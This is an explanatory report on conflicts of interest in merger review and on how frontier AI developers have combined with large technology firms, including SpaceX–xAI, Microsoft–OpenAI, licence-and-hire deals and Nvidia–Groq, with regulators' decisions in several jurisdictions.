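# Conflicts of interest in merger review and the consolidation of frontier AI developers

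## How merger review works and when the reviewer has a conflict of interest

In merger review, a competition authority examines a merger or acquisition, usually before the companies complete it, to judge whether the combined company would face too little competition. The authority can then let the deal proceed, require changes or try to stop it. A single decision can add or destroy billions in value for the companies' owners, so lawyers and economists have long worried about what the people who make it, or their superiors, might stand to gain.

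That worry now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies (often called "labs") that train AI models at or near the most capable level. There are only a handful, they need vast amounts of capital, and some might one day want to merge. Some governments are considering taking shares in them. A government that did so would own part of a company whose mergers its own officials review, though it might still judge them fairly. The evidence on whether it would comes almost entirely from other industries, where political connections and state ownership have a longer history, and applying it to AI takes some care. People also disagree about whether such mergers would be good in themselves. Fewer, larger developers might be easier to supervise for safety, but merging might also give too few companies too much power.

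Most of the leading developers are American, so the US procedure matters most.

### The American test

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Because of the word "may," the government does not have to wait for prices to rise or prove that they certainly will. Two agencies enforce the rule: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which does so through its Antitrust Division.

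Under the test, prices, quality, innovation and wages count only so far as they depend on competition. It is irrelevant whether a deal would please a senator, save a factory or raise the value of shares the Treasury owns. AI safety's place in the test is uncertain. A lawyer could argue that developers compete on safety as they do on quality, but the Act does not make safety a separate ground.

For six decades, companies could complete a merger before facing a lawsuit over it. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, judges were often unwilling to break up the merged company even when the agencies proved in court that the merger was unlawful. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify the agencies of large deals and wait before closing them.

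### From filing to decision

According to the FTC's website, the buyer and the seller each file a form with both the FTC and the Department of Justice. *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026), a set of teaching notes for law students at Georgetown University, gives the current thresholds. A deal worth more than $535.5 million needs a filing unless an exemption applies. A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million needs one only if the companies are large enough. An investor who buys up to 10% of a company's voting shares and does not intend to influence its management is exempt, unless the investor has a seat on the board.

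The form contains no market shares or arguments about competition. Its most revealing items are usually the studies of markets and rivals that the companies' executives had when they agreed to the deal. The agencies introduced a much longer form in February 2025, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), the agencies have since gone back to accepting the old form, which is nearly fifty years old. Reviewers therefore start with less information than they had in 2025.

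Once the filings are complete, the companies must wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a cash tender offer or a purchase out of bankruptcy. During that time the two agencies agree which of them, if either, will investigate. They usually decide based on experience with the industry, but Collins describes disputes that last until the final day of the waiting period and says attempts to assign whole industries to one agency have failed. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies reported 2,006 deals, and the agencies opened investigations into 189 of them.

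If neither agency sees a problem, the agencies can end the 30-day wait early, which lawyers call early termination. They grant it at their discretion, and the share of requests they grant has varied widely. In fiscal 2020 they granted 861 of 1,133 requests. They suspended the practice in February 2021, granted none of the 780 requests in fiscal 2023, and after resuming it in 2025 granted 265 of that year's 911. As a favour, early termination saves a company a few weeks at most, but an official gives up almost nothing by granting it.

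If the agency neither ends the initial waiting period early nor lets it expire, it issues a second request, a demand for more information that opens an in-depth investigation. The companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and then waited, in most cases, another 30 days. Collins writes that a second request tends to follow from incriminating company documents, serious complaints from customers, a merger that leaves four or fewer competitors, or the loss of an unusually aggressive rival. At the DOJ, the assistant attorney general for antitrust authorises the request and usually delegates this to a deputy. At the FTC, the commission typically delegates it to the chairman or a single commissioner. One official can therefore commit two companies to a long investigation. Answering the request typically takes between 8 and 38 weeks. According to the law firm Dechert,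 significant merger investigations under the Biden administration lasted 11.3 months on average from the announcement of the deal, and the latest nine averaged 9.9 months.

The agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal 2025, about 2.1% of the deals in which they could have done so. The rate was much higher for the largest deals. Four of the 19 transactions worth more than $10 billion received a second request, although 19 deals are too few to establish a reliable rate. A merger of two frontier AI developers would very probably be worth more than $10 billion. Reviewers who need more time can also suggest that the buyer withdraw its filing and submit it again, which restarts the 30 days, instead of issuing a second request. The DOJ has also introduced a narrower kind of second request. *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, a Law360 article by lawyers, describes this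 as a sign of a friendlier attitude to business.

At the end of the in-depth phase the agency closes the investigation, settles or sues. A settlement usually requires the companies to sell part of the business to someone who will compete with them. When Synopsys bought Ansys, another maker of software tools, for $35 billion, the FTC required both to sell off products to a third company, Keysight. A judge must approve the DOJ's settlements, whereas the FTC approves its own. If the agency sues, it asks a federal judge for an injunction. The FTC did so in August 2025 against Edwards Lifesciences, which wanted to buy the only other company with a clinical trial under way for a particular heart valve device, and the companies abandoned the deal after the judge ruled against them. The FTC used to follow such an injunction with a trial before its own administrative judge. It is now moving its merger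 cases entirely into the federal courts, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies not to resist the change, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. The FTC and DOJ counted 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025. Five were lawsuits, five were settlements that the agencies announced with formal orders, and in the remaining eight the companies restructured or abandoned the deal.

Merger review constrains an official who wants to hurt a company more than one who wants to help it. An agency has to persuade a judge to stop a merger, but it can let one through by doing nothing, often without giving public reasons. An official who wanted to hurt a company could still do damage with a second request, since delay alone kills some deals, but a court could eventually overrule the official. No court has to approve an official's decision to help a company by letting the waiting period expire.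 The agencies can still sue later under different leadership, because expiry gives the companies no immunity. State attorneys general can also sue on their own, and in the first half of 2026 they took on two large media deals, as Law360 reported in *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*.

### Measuring concentration

To judge whether a market has so few competitors that a merger deserves suspicion, reviewers usually use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market of a hundred companies with 1% each scores 100.

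Suppose five firms hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares, 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined 25% share contributes 625 points instead of 325, so the index rises by 300 to 2,550. The rise always equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 15 × 10, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

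In their Merger Guidelines, the agencies explain how they use such figures. The current version, issued in December 2023, replaced separate guidelines from 2010 and 2020, according to Hemli and Java's *DOJ and FTC Finalize New Merger Guidelines*. The second Trump administration kept the Biden-era text, according to a survey in the Global Legal Post. In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the agency was relying on it to assess AI deals, as Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*.

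Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. They presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The five-firm merger, which raises the index by 300 points, to 2,550, easily meets this test. It would have narrowly met the 2010 test, which required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. The change matters more in a slightly less concentrated market. If six firms hold 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10% of a market, a merger of the two smallest raises the index from 1,850 to 2,050. The 2010 guidelines would have called for a close look at that merger, while under the 2023 guidelines the agencies presume it is unlawful. Companies can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that new competitors are about to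 enter, and judges are free to disagree with the guidelines.

The arithmetic is exact, but the shares depend on a prior judgement about what belongs in the market. If reviewers decided that the first five firms competed in a market twice as large, with the other half held by hundreds of tiny sellers, every share would halve. The index before the merger would fall to about 560, the merger would add 75, and the presumption would no longer apply. Authorities do disagree about such judgements. In February 2026 the DOJ cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest libraries of stock photographs, without conditions, in part because it saw image-generating AI as a growing source of competition. The British authority cleared the same deal in May only on condition that Shutterstock's editorial business be sold, as Goodwin reports. Defining the market leaves reviewers a lot of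 discretion even when they act in good faith. In a merger between two AI labs, they would have to choose between a market for the most capable models alone and one that includes cheaper and freely downloadable models, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

### Britain and the European Union

In the United Kingdom and the European Union, the authority can block a deal itself, and the companies must go to court to overturn the decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requires companies to notify it of deals above certain turnover thresholds and wait for its approval. It can prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies a test much like the American one, a substantial lessening of competition. Most companies don't have to notify the CMA, but it can call in a deal for review, even after completion.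 Both authorities publish their reasons when they clear a merger, so readers can check an approval, which is seldom possible under the American practice of letting the review period expire without comment. British ministers may also intervene on a few public-interest grounds set out in statute, such as media plurality and financial stability. In April 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would give more weight to scale, investment and resilience in a merger's favour, and it plans to finish them by the end of the year, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

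### Who can direct the reviewers

The DOJ, a cabinet department, has always been close to the president. The president can dismiss at will the assistant attorney general who heads its Antitrust Division. Gail Slater left that post in February 2026, less than a year after taking office, amid press reports of friction with the rest of the administration over particular cases.

Congress designed the FTC to be more independent. It gave the agency five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three of them to come from one party, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the executive.

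In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no misconduct and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution places the executive power in one president, so officers who exercise it must answer to him, which they cannot do unless he can remove them. He noted that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. His examples of its rulemaking included its power in merger review to determine what documents a company must hand over when it wants to buy another. He concluded that all of this was executive work, and the Court overruled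 *Humphrey's Executor* outright.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. She also criticized the majority's exception for the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history. American law can therefore still protect a body from the president, but only on narrow grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

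It is hard to say how much this changes in practice. The White House already had considerable influence over the FTC, as lawyers at the firm Weil pointed out after the ruling. In their view, the old protection may have given a voice to commissioners from the party out of power. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* described the agency as now being as beholden to the White House as the DOJ is. Legally, the president can dismiss the people at both agencies who authorise second requests, approve settlements and decide whether to sue. He cannot rewrite the Clayton Act or order a judge to block a merger. The Court left open whether he can directly remove the lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

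### What makes a review conflicted

A merger review is conflicted when the people who sign or vote on the decision, or those with power to instruct or dismiss them, stand to gain or lose from the outcome in a way unrelated to the legal test. A newspaper columnist with a strong opinion does not count because columnists lack that power. An ordinary salary does not create a conflict because it does not depend on which way the decision goes. The gain can be something other than money, such as campaign support or a better job. A commissioner who takes pride in keeping prices down also gains from blocking a bad merger, but this is not a conflict because that gain comes from applying the test as intended.

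A reviewer can meet this definition without having done anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps aside even if she is certain she would be fair, and a conflicted reviewer may likewise reach the right answer. Read literally, the definition makes every review under an elected president slightly conflicted, because elected politicians win or lose votes by almost everything their governments do. It is therefore useful to treat a conflict as a matter of degree, which grows with the size of the gain and with how much control the person who stands to gain has over the reviewers.

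Several related problems resemble a conflict of interest but call for different remedies. One is regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. It can arise from shared background or reliance on the industry's expertise, and a captured official may have no personal stake in a given case. Capture usually favours the whole industry, while a conflict of interest can favour one company over its rivals.

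Ordinary lobbying is part of merger review. Collins advises merging companies to get well-prepared executives in front of the agency's staff early, because the first coherent account of a deal often sticks. Staff know that the companies have an interest in the outcome and discount what they hear. A conflict of interest arises only when someone offers the decision-maker, or the decision-maker's superior, something of value that depends on the result.

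Ideology explains much of the variation between administrations. Under Biden, the agencies almost stopped granting early termination and largely gave up negotiated settlements. Both returned under Trump, and these changes affected deals of every kind. Officials in the two administrations disagree about how often mergers harm competition, which is a disagreement about how to apply the test. A rough check is whether the decision would stay the same if the companies' names were swapped. If it would, it probably came from the officials' beliefs. The check doesn't settle every case. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its competitor Interpublic in 2025, the FTC's settlement forbade the merged company to coordinate with others in steering advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The FTC said this protected competition. A critic could see a benefit to publishers friendly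 to the administration, but to establish a conflict of interest would still have to show that the deciders or their superiors stood to gain.

Openly declared industrial policy differs again, because it changes the test itself. If the EU adopts its draft guidelines, a reviewer who counts resilience in a merger's favor will be applying a published criterion to every company under review. People who think the criterion is foolish can argue against it and challenge its use in court.

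### Four cases

An official who owns shares in one of the merging companies has a clear conflict of interest, but this kind is the easiest to fix. A federal criminal statute forbids executive-branch employees to take part in matters that affect their financial interests, with exceptions for small holdings, so the official sells the shares or hands the case to a colleague. The statute does not cover the president or the vice president. Shares in a competitor of the merging companies can be just as troublesome. Collins explains that antitrust staff give little weight to competitors' complaints because a merger that reduces competition tends to raise the prices that all sellers in the market can charge, including rivals. An official who owns a rival's shares may therefore profit most from approving the mergers that the law forbids.

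A president who favours a donor does not sign merger decisions himself, so his conflict of interest affects a review only through his power over the officials who do. Before *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president who wanted the FTC to help a friend could not lawfully dismiss commissioners for refusing; now he can. The review is conflicted if he hopes the outcome will bring further donations or fears it will end them. If the donor gave years ago out of shared conviction and will give again whatever happens, there is no conflict, although gratitude can have much the same effect. Outsiders can seldom tell what a president expects, which is one reason researchers look for patterns across many decisions. Recusal does not help much, because the president has no superior who could take over the matter.

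When a treasury holds shares in a merging company, the gain is visible and measurable, but no individual receives it. This still fits the definition of a conflict of interest because the government can direct the reviewers and gains when the company's value rises, including when it rises because customers have fewer alternatives. If a state owned 10% of a company and a merger added $50 billion to that company's value, the state would be $5 billion better off on paper.

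Owning shares in a company gives a government a reason to favor that company, which corporate tax mostly does not. Tax does give every government a stake in every company, and a merger that raises profits across an industry brings in more revenue, though nobody calls all merger reviews conflicted for that reason. But when one firm merely takes business from another, tax revenue barely changes, while a shareholder in the first firm gains. The conflict would be considerably weaker if the government's holding were small and belonged to a fund that ministers cannot instruct, and considerably stronger if it were large and under a minister's control.

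Finally, a government may want a national champion, meaning a domestic company large enough to compete with foreign giants. Whether this creates a conflict of interest depends on the law the reviewers apply. If the legal test includes scale, a reviewer who clears a merger on that ground is doing her job. If the test covers only competition, and a minister pressures the reviewers to approve a merger to create a national champion, the review is conflicted because the minister seeks a gain that the test excludes. This is true even if the minister is sincere and nobody profits personally. The hardest case is a government that owns shares in its champion. It can defend the merger on strategic grounds while gaining financially, and an outsider who sees only the approval cannot tell which motive produced it.

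## How frontier AI developers combine, with and without a merger filing

Few of the deals that tie AI developers to larger companies have gone through an ordinary merger review. In the largest deal, one man already controlled both companies. More often, the larger company bought a minority stake and supplied computing power, or licensed a start-up's technology and hired the people who built it. Officials had to decide whether such a deal counted as a merger before they could ask whether it harmed competition.

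### SpaceX and xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired his AI developer, xAI, in exchange for shares. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, citing people familiar with the deal. American deals worth more than $535.5 million normally need a merger filing. The price of xAI was more than 450 times that amount, yet the companies probably did not file.

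*The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* (Patel, 2026) explains the likely reason. The HSR rules treat a parent and everything it controls as one "person", and the parent can be a human being. If the buyer and the target belong to the same person, the deal needs no filing. Controlling a company means holding at least half of its voting securities or having a contractual right to choose at least half of its directors. Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity but 79% of its votes. Patel could not establish whether Musk also controlled xAI, because the governance documents were not public. Neither company had confirmed or denied a filing.

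Documents published since then mostly support the exemption. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the purchase as a transaction "between entities under common control", but that is an accounting term with its own test, so it doesn't settle whether the exemption applied. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) is more useful. It shows that on 11 March the agencies cleared Tesla, Valor Equity Partners, DFJ Growth and two other funds for acquisitions in which Musk was the other party. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), Tesla was turning its investment in xAI into a small stake in SpaceX. PYMNTS reported that FTC records in June also named Musk as the buyer of Mesh Optical Technologies. The agencies therefore seem to regard Musk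 as the person who controls SpaceX. If he also had half the votes at xAI, SpaceX did not have to file.

The merger's absence from the March list is weak evidence that no filing was made. The agencies must publish a notice when they end a waiting period early, but they publish none when the period runs out.

Musk owns only about 18% of Tesla, so it counts as a separate person and the exemption did not cover its small stake. That stake needed clearance even though the $250 billion purchase behind it apparently did not.

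A full review might well have ended in approval, because SpaceX did not train frontier models and the merger left as many frontier developers as before. Section 7 of the Clayton Act still applies to the merger, and the agencies could sue years later. Patel outlines one argument they might use. A week before the merger, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre. If SpaceX built it and computing in orbit proved cheaper, the company could favour xAI and deny rival developers the same capacity. Patel concedes that nobody has shown that such computing works at commercial scale and that courts are wary of blocking mergers over speculative markets.

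### Microsoft and OpenAI

Developers need enormous computing capacity, and the cloud companies that have it also have money to invest. A partnership can give the cloud company a great deal of influence over the developer without making it the owner.

Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* sets out the three levels of influence in British merger law. At the lowest, material influence, an investor can affect a company's policy but not decide it. With de facto control, the investor can decide policy in practice but lacks the legal power to do so. The highest level is legal control. A deal can count as a merger only if it takes the investor to a level it did not have before, so each level is in effect a control threshold, the degree of influence at which a deal becomes a merger in law. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies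 must together have more than 25% of the supply of some product or service.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) applies this test to Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property, but it had no right to appoint a director. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft in advance, and reinstated him four days later. The CMA thought Microsoft might have been important in securing his return, which could mean that Microsoft's influence had grown into control. The CMA opened an investigation on 8 December.

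Fifteen months later the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. It had examined Microsoft's investment, its role in governance, its rights to OpenAI's technology and its supply of computing, which was an especially important factor. In January 2025, with the investigation still open, the companies announced that they had replaced most of Microsoft's exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. This allowed OpenAI to build data centres with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX in a joint venture called Stargate. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want more suppliers regardless of the investigation, but companies under investigation can evidently change the facts on which an authority's jurisdiction depends.

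The CMA believes Microsoft crossed the first threshold, material influence, in 2019, and Microsoft accepts that. According to a footnote in the decision, CMA staff saw no reason at the time to investigate a young company that sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft sent them a briefing note in February 2023, after its $10 billion investment, they decided that its level of influence had probably not changed since 2019. By the time the CMA did investigate, the deadline for challenging the 2019 step had passed. It therefore never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition, and it warned that its decision should not be read as a finding that no concerns arise.

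Vaithyanathan (2026) recounts in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that Microsoft and OpenAI restructured their relationship again in October 2025. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal on computing. She argues that OpenAI is still dependent, but in a different form. That seems right, but the new arrangement seems unlikely to change the CMA's decision. Microsoft's stake is far from a majority, and it has less hold over OpenAI's computing than it had when the CMA decided.

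Some critics suspected that politics influenced the CMA's decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that the authority formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the decision the next day, having done the work beforehand. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported claims that government pressure on regulators to promote growth had guided the result. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the authority. The critics offered no evidence that the government had told the CMA what to decide, and the published reasoning is detailed and plausible. But the CMA wrote that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control. Where officials could defend either answer,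 pressure could change the decision without making the written reasons look wrong.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In a licence-and-hire deal, which American lawyers also call a "reverse acquihire", a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024, when it made such a deal with Inflection, a start-up that had built its own models and a chatbot called Pi, and hired most of its staff. According to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. In June, Amazon hired the founders and about two thirds of the employees of Adept, another model developer. In August, Google licensed technology from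 the chatbot company Character.AI and hired its founders.

The next deals were much larger and mostly involved start-ups that supplied AI developers or made tools. In a letter asking the FTC and DOJ to act, Elizabeth Warren and other senators describe three of them (U.S. Senate, 2026). In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new AI lab. Scale AI's largest customer, Google, and many others then cut ties with it because they saw it as part of a competitor. Within weeks Scale AI had dismissed 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Although Meta did not have a majority, the deal affected the market much as a takeover would have.

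In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and its research team. Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of Windsurf for an estimated $250 million. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, a review for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Çavuş asks why Google paid almost ten times as much for only part of the company. The simplest answer is that Google hired the people who made Windsurf valuable. The two payments add up to $2.65 billion, not far below the $3 billion that OpenAI had reportedly discussed paying for all of Windsurf a few months earlier. If that total reflects Windsurf's value, Google obtained about nine tenths of it without acquiring the company.

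Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, made the largest of these deals in December 2025. It took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. The senators' letter gives the price as $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Soon afterwards, the Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review, and sent the company a formal request for information. The investigation became public nine months later, when the *New York Times* reported it, citing two anonymous sources.

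The investigators have a hard case to make. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, notes that antitrust law generally looks for a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. Nvidia can answer that Groq still exists, that it can license its designs to others and that engineers are free to change jobs. All of that may be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before. The senators quote a government rule against avoidance, under which officials must ignore any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the filing requirement and look at the substance of the transaction. Investigators therefore need evidence of purpose, most likely from internal documents, but Nvidia can point to ordinary reasons for preferring a licence, such as speed.

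Even if they succeed, the penalty may be small. Reuters says the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Patel mentions a record civil penalty of $5.6 million, which three oil producers paid for combining their operations before the waiting period ended. That is about 0.03% of the $17 billion price. A bigger case could bring a bigger fine, but the fine would have to be far larger to deter a company of Nvidia's size. In August 2026, with the investigation still open, Nvidia was reportedly planning a similar deal with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a licence, investing another $1 billion and taking on more than a hundred staff.

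The president's son may have a financial interest in the outcome of the investigation. *规避反垄断审查？*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists 1789 Capital among Groq's investors. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in that firm, and his father can dismiss the officials who decide the case. Undoing the deal could cost Groq's investors money, while Nvidia would pay any fine. If a son's gain counts as his father's, this comes close to a conflicted review. There is no public sign of interference, however. The department opened the investigation under this president, and it has an ordinary reason to leave the deal in place, since agencies find completed transactions difficult to unwind in any industry.

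### What authorities in four jurisdictions decided

Vaithyanathan counts eight transactions between AI companies and large technology firms that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, and she names six. A dash in the table marks a combination for which she gives no ruling.

| Deal | United Kingdom | Germany | European Union | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a merger | Outside merger control | – | – |
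| Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger | – | – | Outside merger control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Not a merger | – | – | – |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared on the merits | – | Referral closed | Review ordered |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | – | – | – | Outside merger control |
| Google and Character.AI | – | – | – | Outside merger control |

In seven of these ten outcomes, the authority decided that it had nothing to review. Only the Inflection deal reached a decision on the merits. The CMA accepted that a licence and a mass hiring could together amount to a merger, then cleared the deal because it found no competition problem serious enough to act on.

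Brazil's authority, CADE, took a different approach. The deal fell below the revenue threshold for mandatory notification, but Article 88(7) of Brazil's competition law lets CADE order a review anyway, and it did so because it thought the arrangement had the economic substance of an ordinary acquisition. This is the clearest example of an authority choosing to look past the form of an AI deal. Yet CADE left Google's deal with Character.AI alone, although that deal also combined a licence with the hiring of the founders. The two deals may differ in ways that justify the different outcomes, such as how many staff moved, but Vaithyanathan does not say whether they do.

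Her article is an opinion piece arguing that merger law is too narrow. She also gives the main counterargument, which is that a threshold low enough to catch every influential partnership would also catch a great deal of ordinary investment, and authorities would need a new way to tell the two apart.

The EU has a similar gap. Çavuş counts at least 25 acquisitions by the largest technology companies in 2025, up from 19 the year before. Fifteen were in AI-related markets. The companies notified the European Commission of only one of the 25, Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz. The total includes some deals in which the buyer took only assets, but it leaves out many licence-and-hire deals because their terms are secret. Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the biggest online platforms, Google had to report seven of its acquisitions to the Commission that year,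 but it maintained that the Commission had no power to review six of them as mergers. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department reportedly said that the Commission was encouraging member states to refer such deals to it when they fall below the EU thresholds.

### The American inquiries

The FTC has looked at these arrangements twice. In early 2024 it used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, to order five companies to hand over information about their AI partnerships and investments. The resulting staff report, published in January 2025, warned of the risk of "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms", a passage that the senators quote. Such a study does not decide whether any particular deal was lawful.

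The second inquiry concerns licence-and-hire deals. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, announced in January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine" them. WilmerHale pointed out that he had several options besides investigating individual deals, such as changing the filing rules, holding workshops or ordering another industry study. According to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026), the FTC's top antitrust official went further in March and said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements.

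In June the agency was still studying the question. Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulators, that his staff had become better at finding such deals before they closed and had included questions about the deals in a public request for comments on the filing process. He had not decided whether the agency's existing powers were enough. He said the companies' view is that "they don't have to file with us at all". Each new billion-dollar deal made him "a little nervous", and he urged companies to stop inventing ways around the law, since they could now expect a fair hearing.

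In the same interview Ferguson called the market for large language models "so competitive right now". He thought that companies mostly buy AI technology to improve their own products, and that deals meant to eliminate a rival would be very hard to spot. An official who believes this will reasonably open fewer investigations, and the belief itself does not suggest a conflict of interest. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an agency is holding back because it trusts the market or as a favour.

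### How concentrated the industry is

The economic consultancy Fideres reports that the three leading consumer chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had about 85% of usage in 2025 and 91% in 2026. The data come from Command Linux, a statistics website, not from an audited source, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. They also measure only usage, and concentration measured by spending may be quite different.

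The American guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If three companies share 91% of a market, the index is lowest when they split that share equally, at 91² ÷ 3, or about 2,760 points before counting anyone else. At 85% it would be about 2,410. Both figures are well above the threshold, so any plausible error in the data would still leave the market highly concentrated, provided that consumer chatbots are the right market.

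The ranking depends on which market is measured. Fideres cites a breakdown by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which OpenAI is strong in consumer products, while Anthropic leads in coding and in sales to businesses that build on its models. A reviewer of a merger between the two would see a different problem in each segment. Fideres also notes that the best models overtake one another every few months, usually by a narrow margin. This can happen even when the concentration index is high, because a few companies can hold nearly the whole market and still compete hard. Ferguson probably had this in mind, though the usual worry is what happens after a merger removes one of them.

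Market shares also don't reflect the investments that link the developers. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and, according to Fideres, is investing $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI and took a position in Anthropic in November 2025, as part of a deal in which Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing. Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic at the same time. Google reportedly secured 14% of Anthropic with a $3 billion investment, according to Çavuş. The index treats ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as products of three independent companies, even though Microsoft and Amazon have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google, which makes Gemini, has a stake in Anthropic.

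Nobody has a good figure for how much this matters. The investors may have few votes, and their money may have let developers compete when they otherwise could not. Vaithyanathan worries that the supplier of computing can learn about a developer's plans and usage by billing for the capacity, and that newcomers have to raise money from companies already tied to their rivals.

### Deciding whether to look

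In most of these cases, the important decision came before any judgement about competition, when officials decided whether to treat a partnership as a merger, use a discretionary power or ask questions about a deal that nobody had notified. Under the definition in the previous section, a conflict of interest can affect these decisions just as it can affect a ruling. Favouring a company is even easier at this stage, because a British or European authority has to publish reasons when it approves a merger but can usually leave a deal alone by doing nothing.

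Decisions not to intervene leave little public record. The public knows that the CMA chose not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2019 and again in 2023, but only because the agency investigated it later and explained the earlier decisions in a footnote. The Groq investigation became known through a leak. The claim that SpaceX did not have to file before it bought xAI is an inference from an accounting note and the names in a list of other deals. Interventions are easier to examine. CADE had to give a reason for reviewing the Inflection deal, and readers can compare that reason with how it handled Character.AI.

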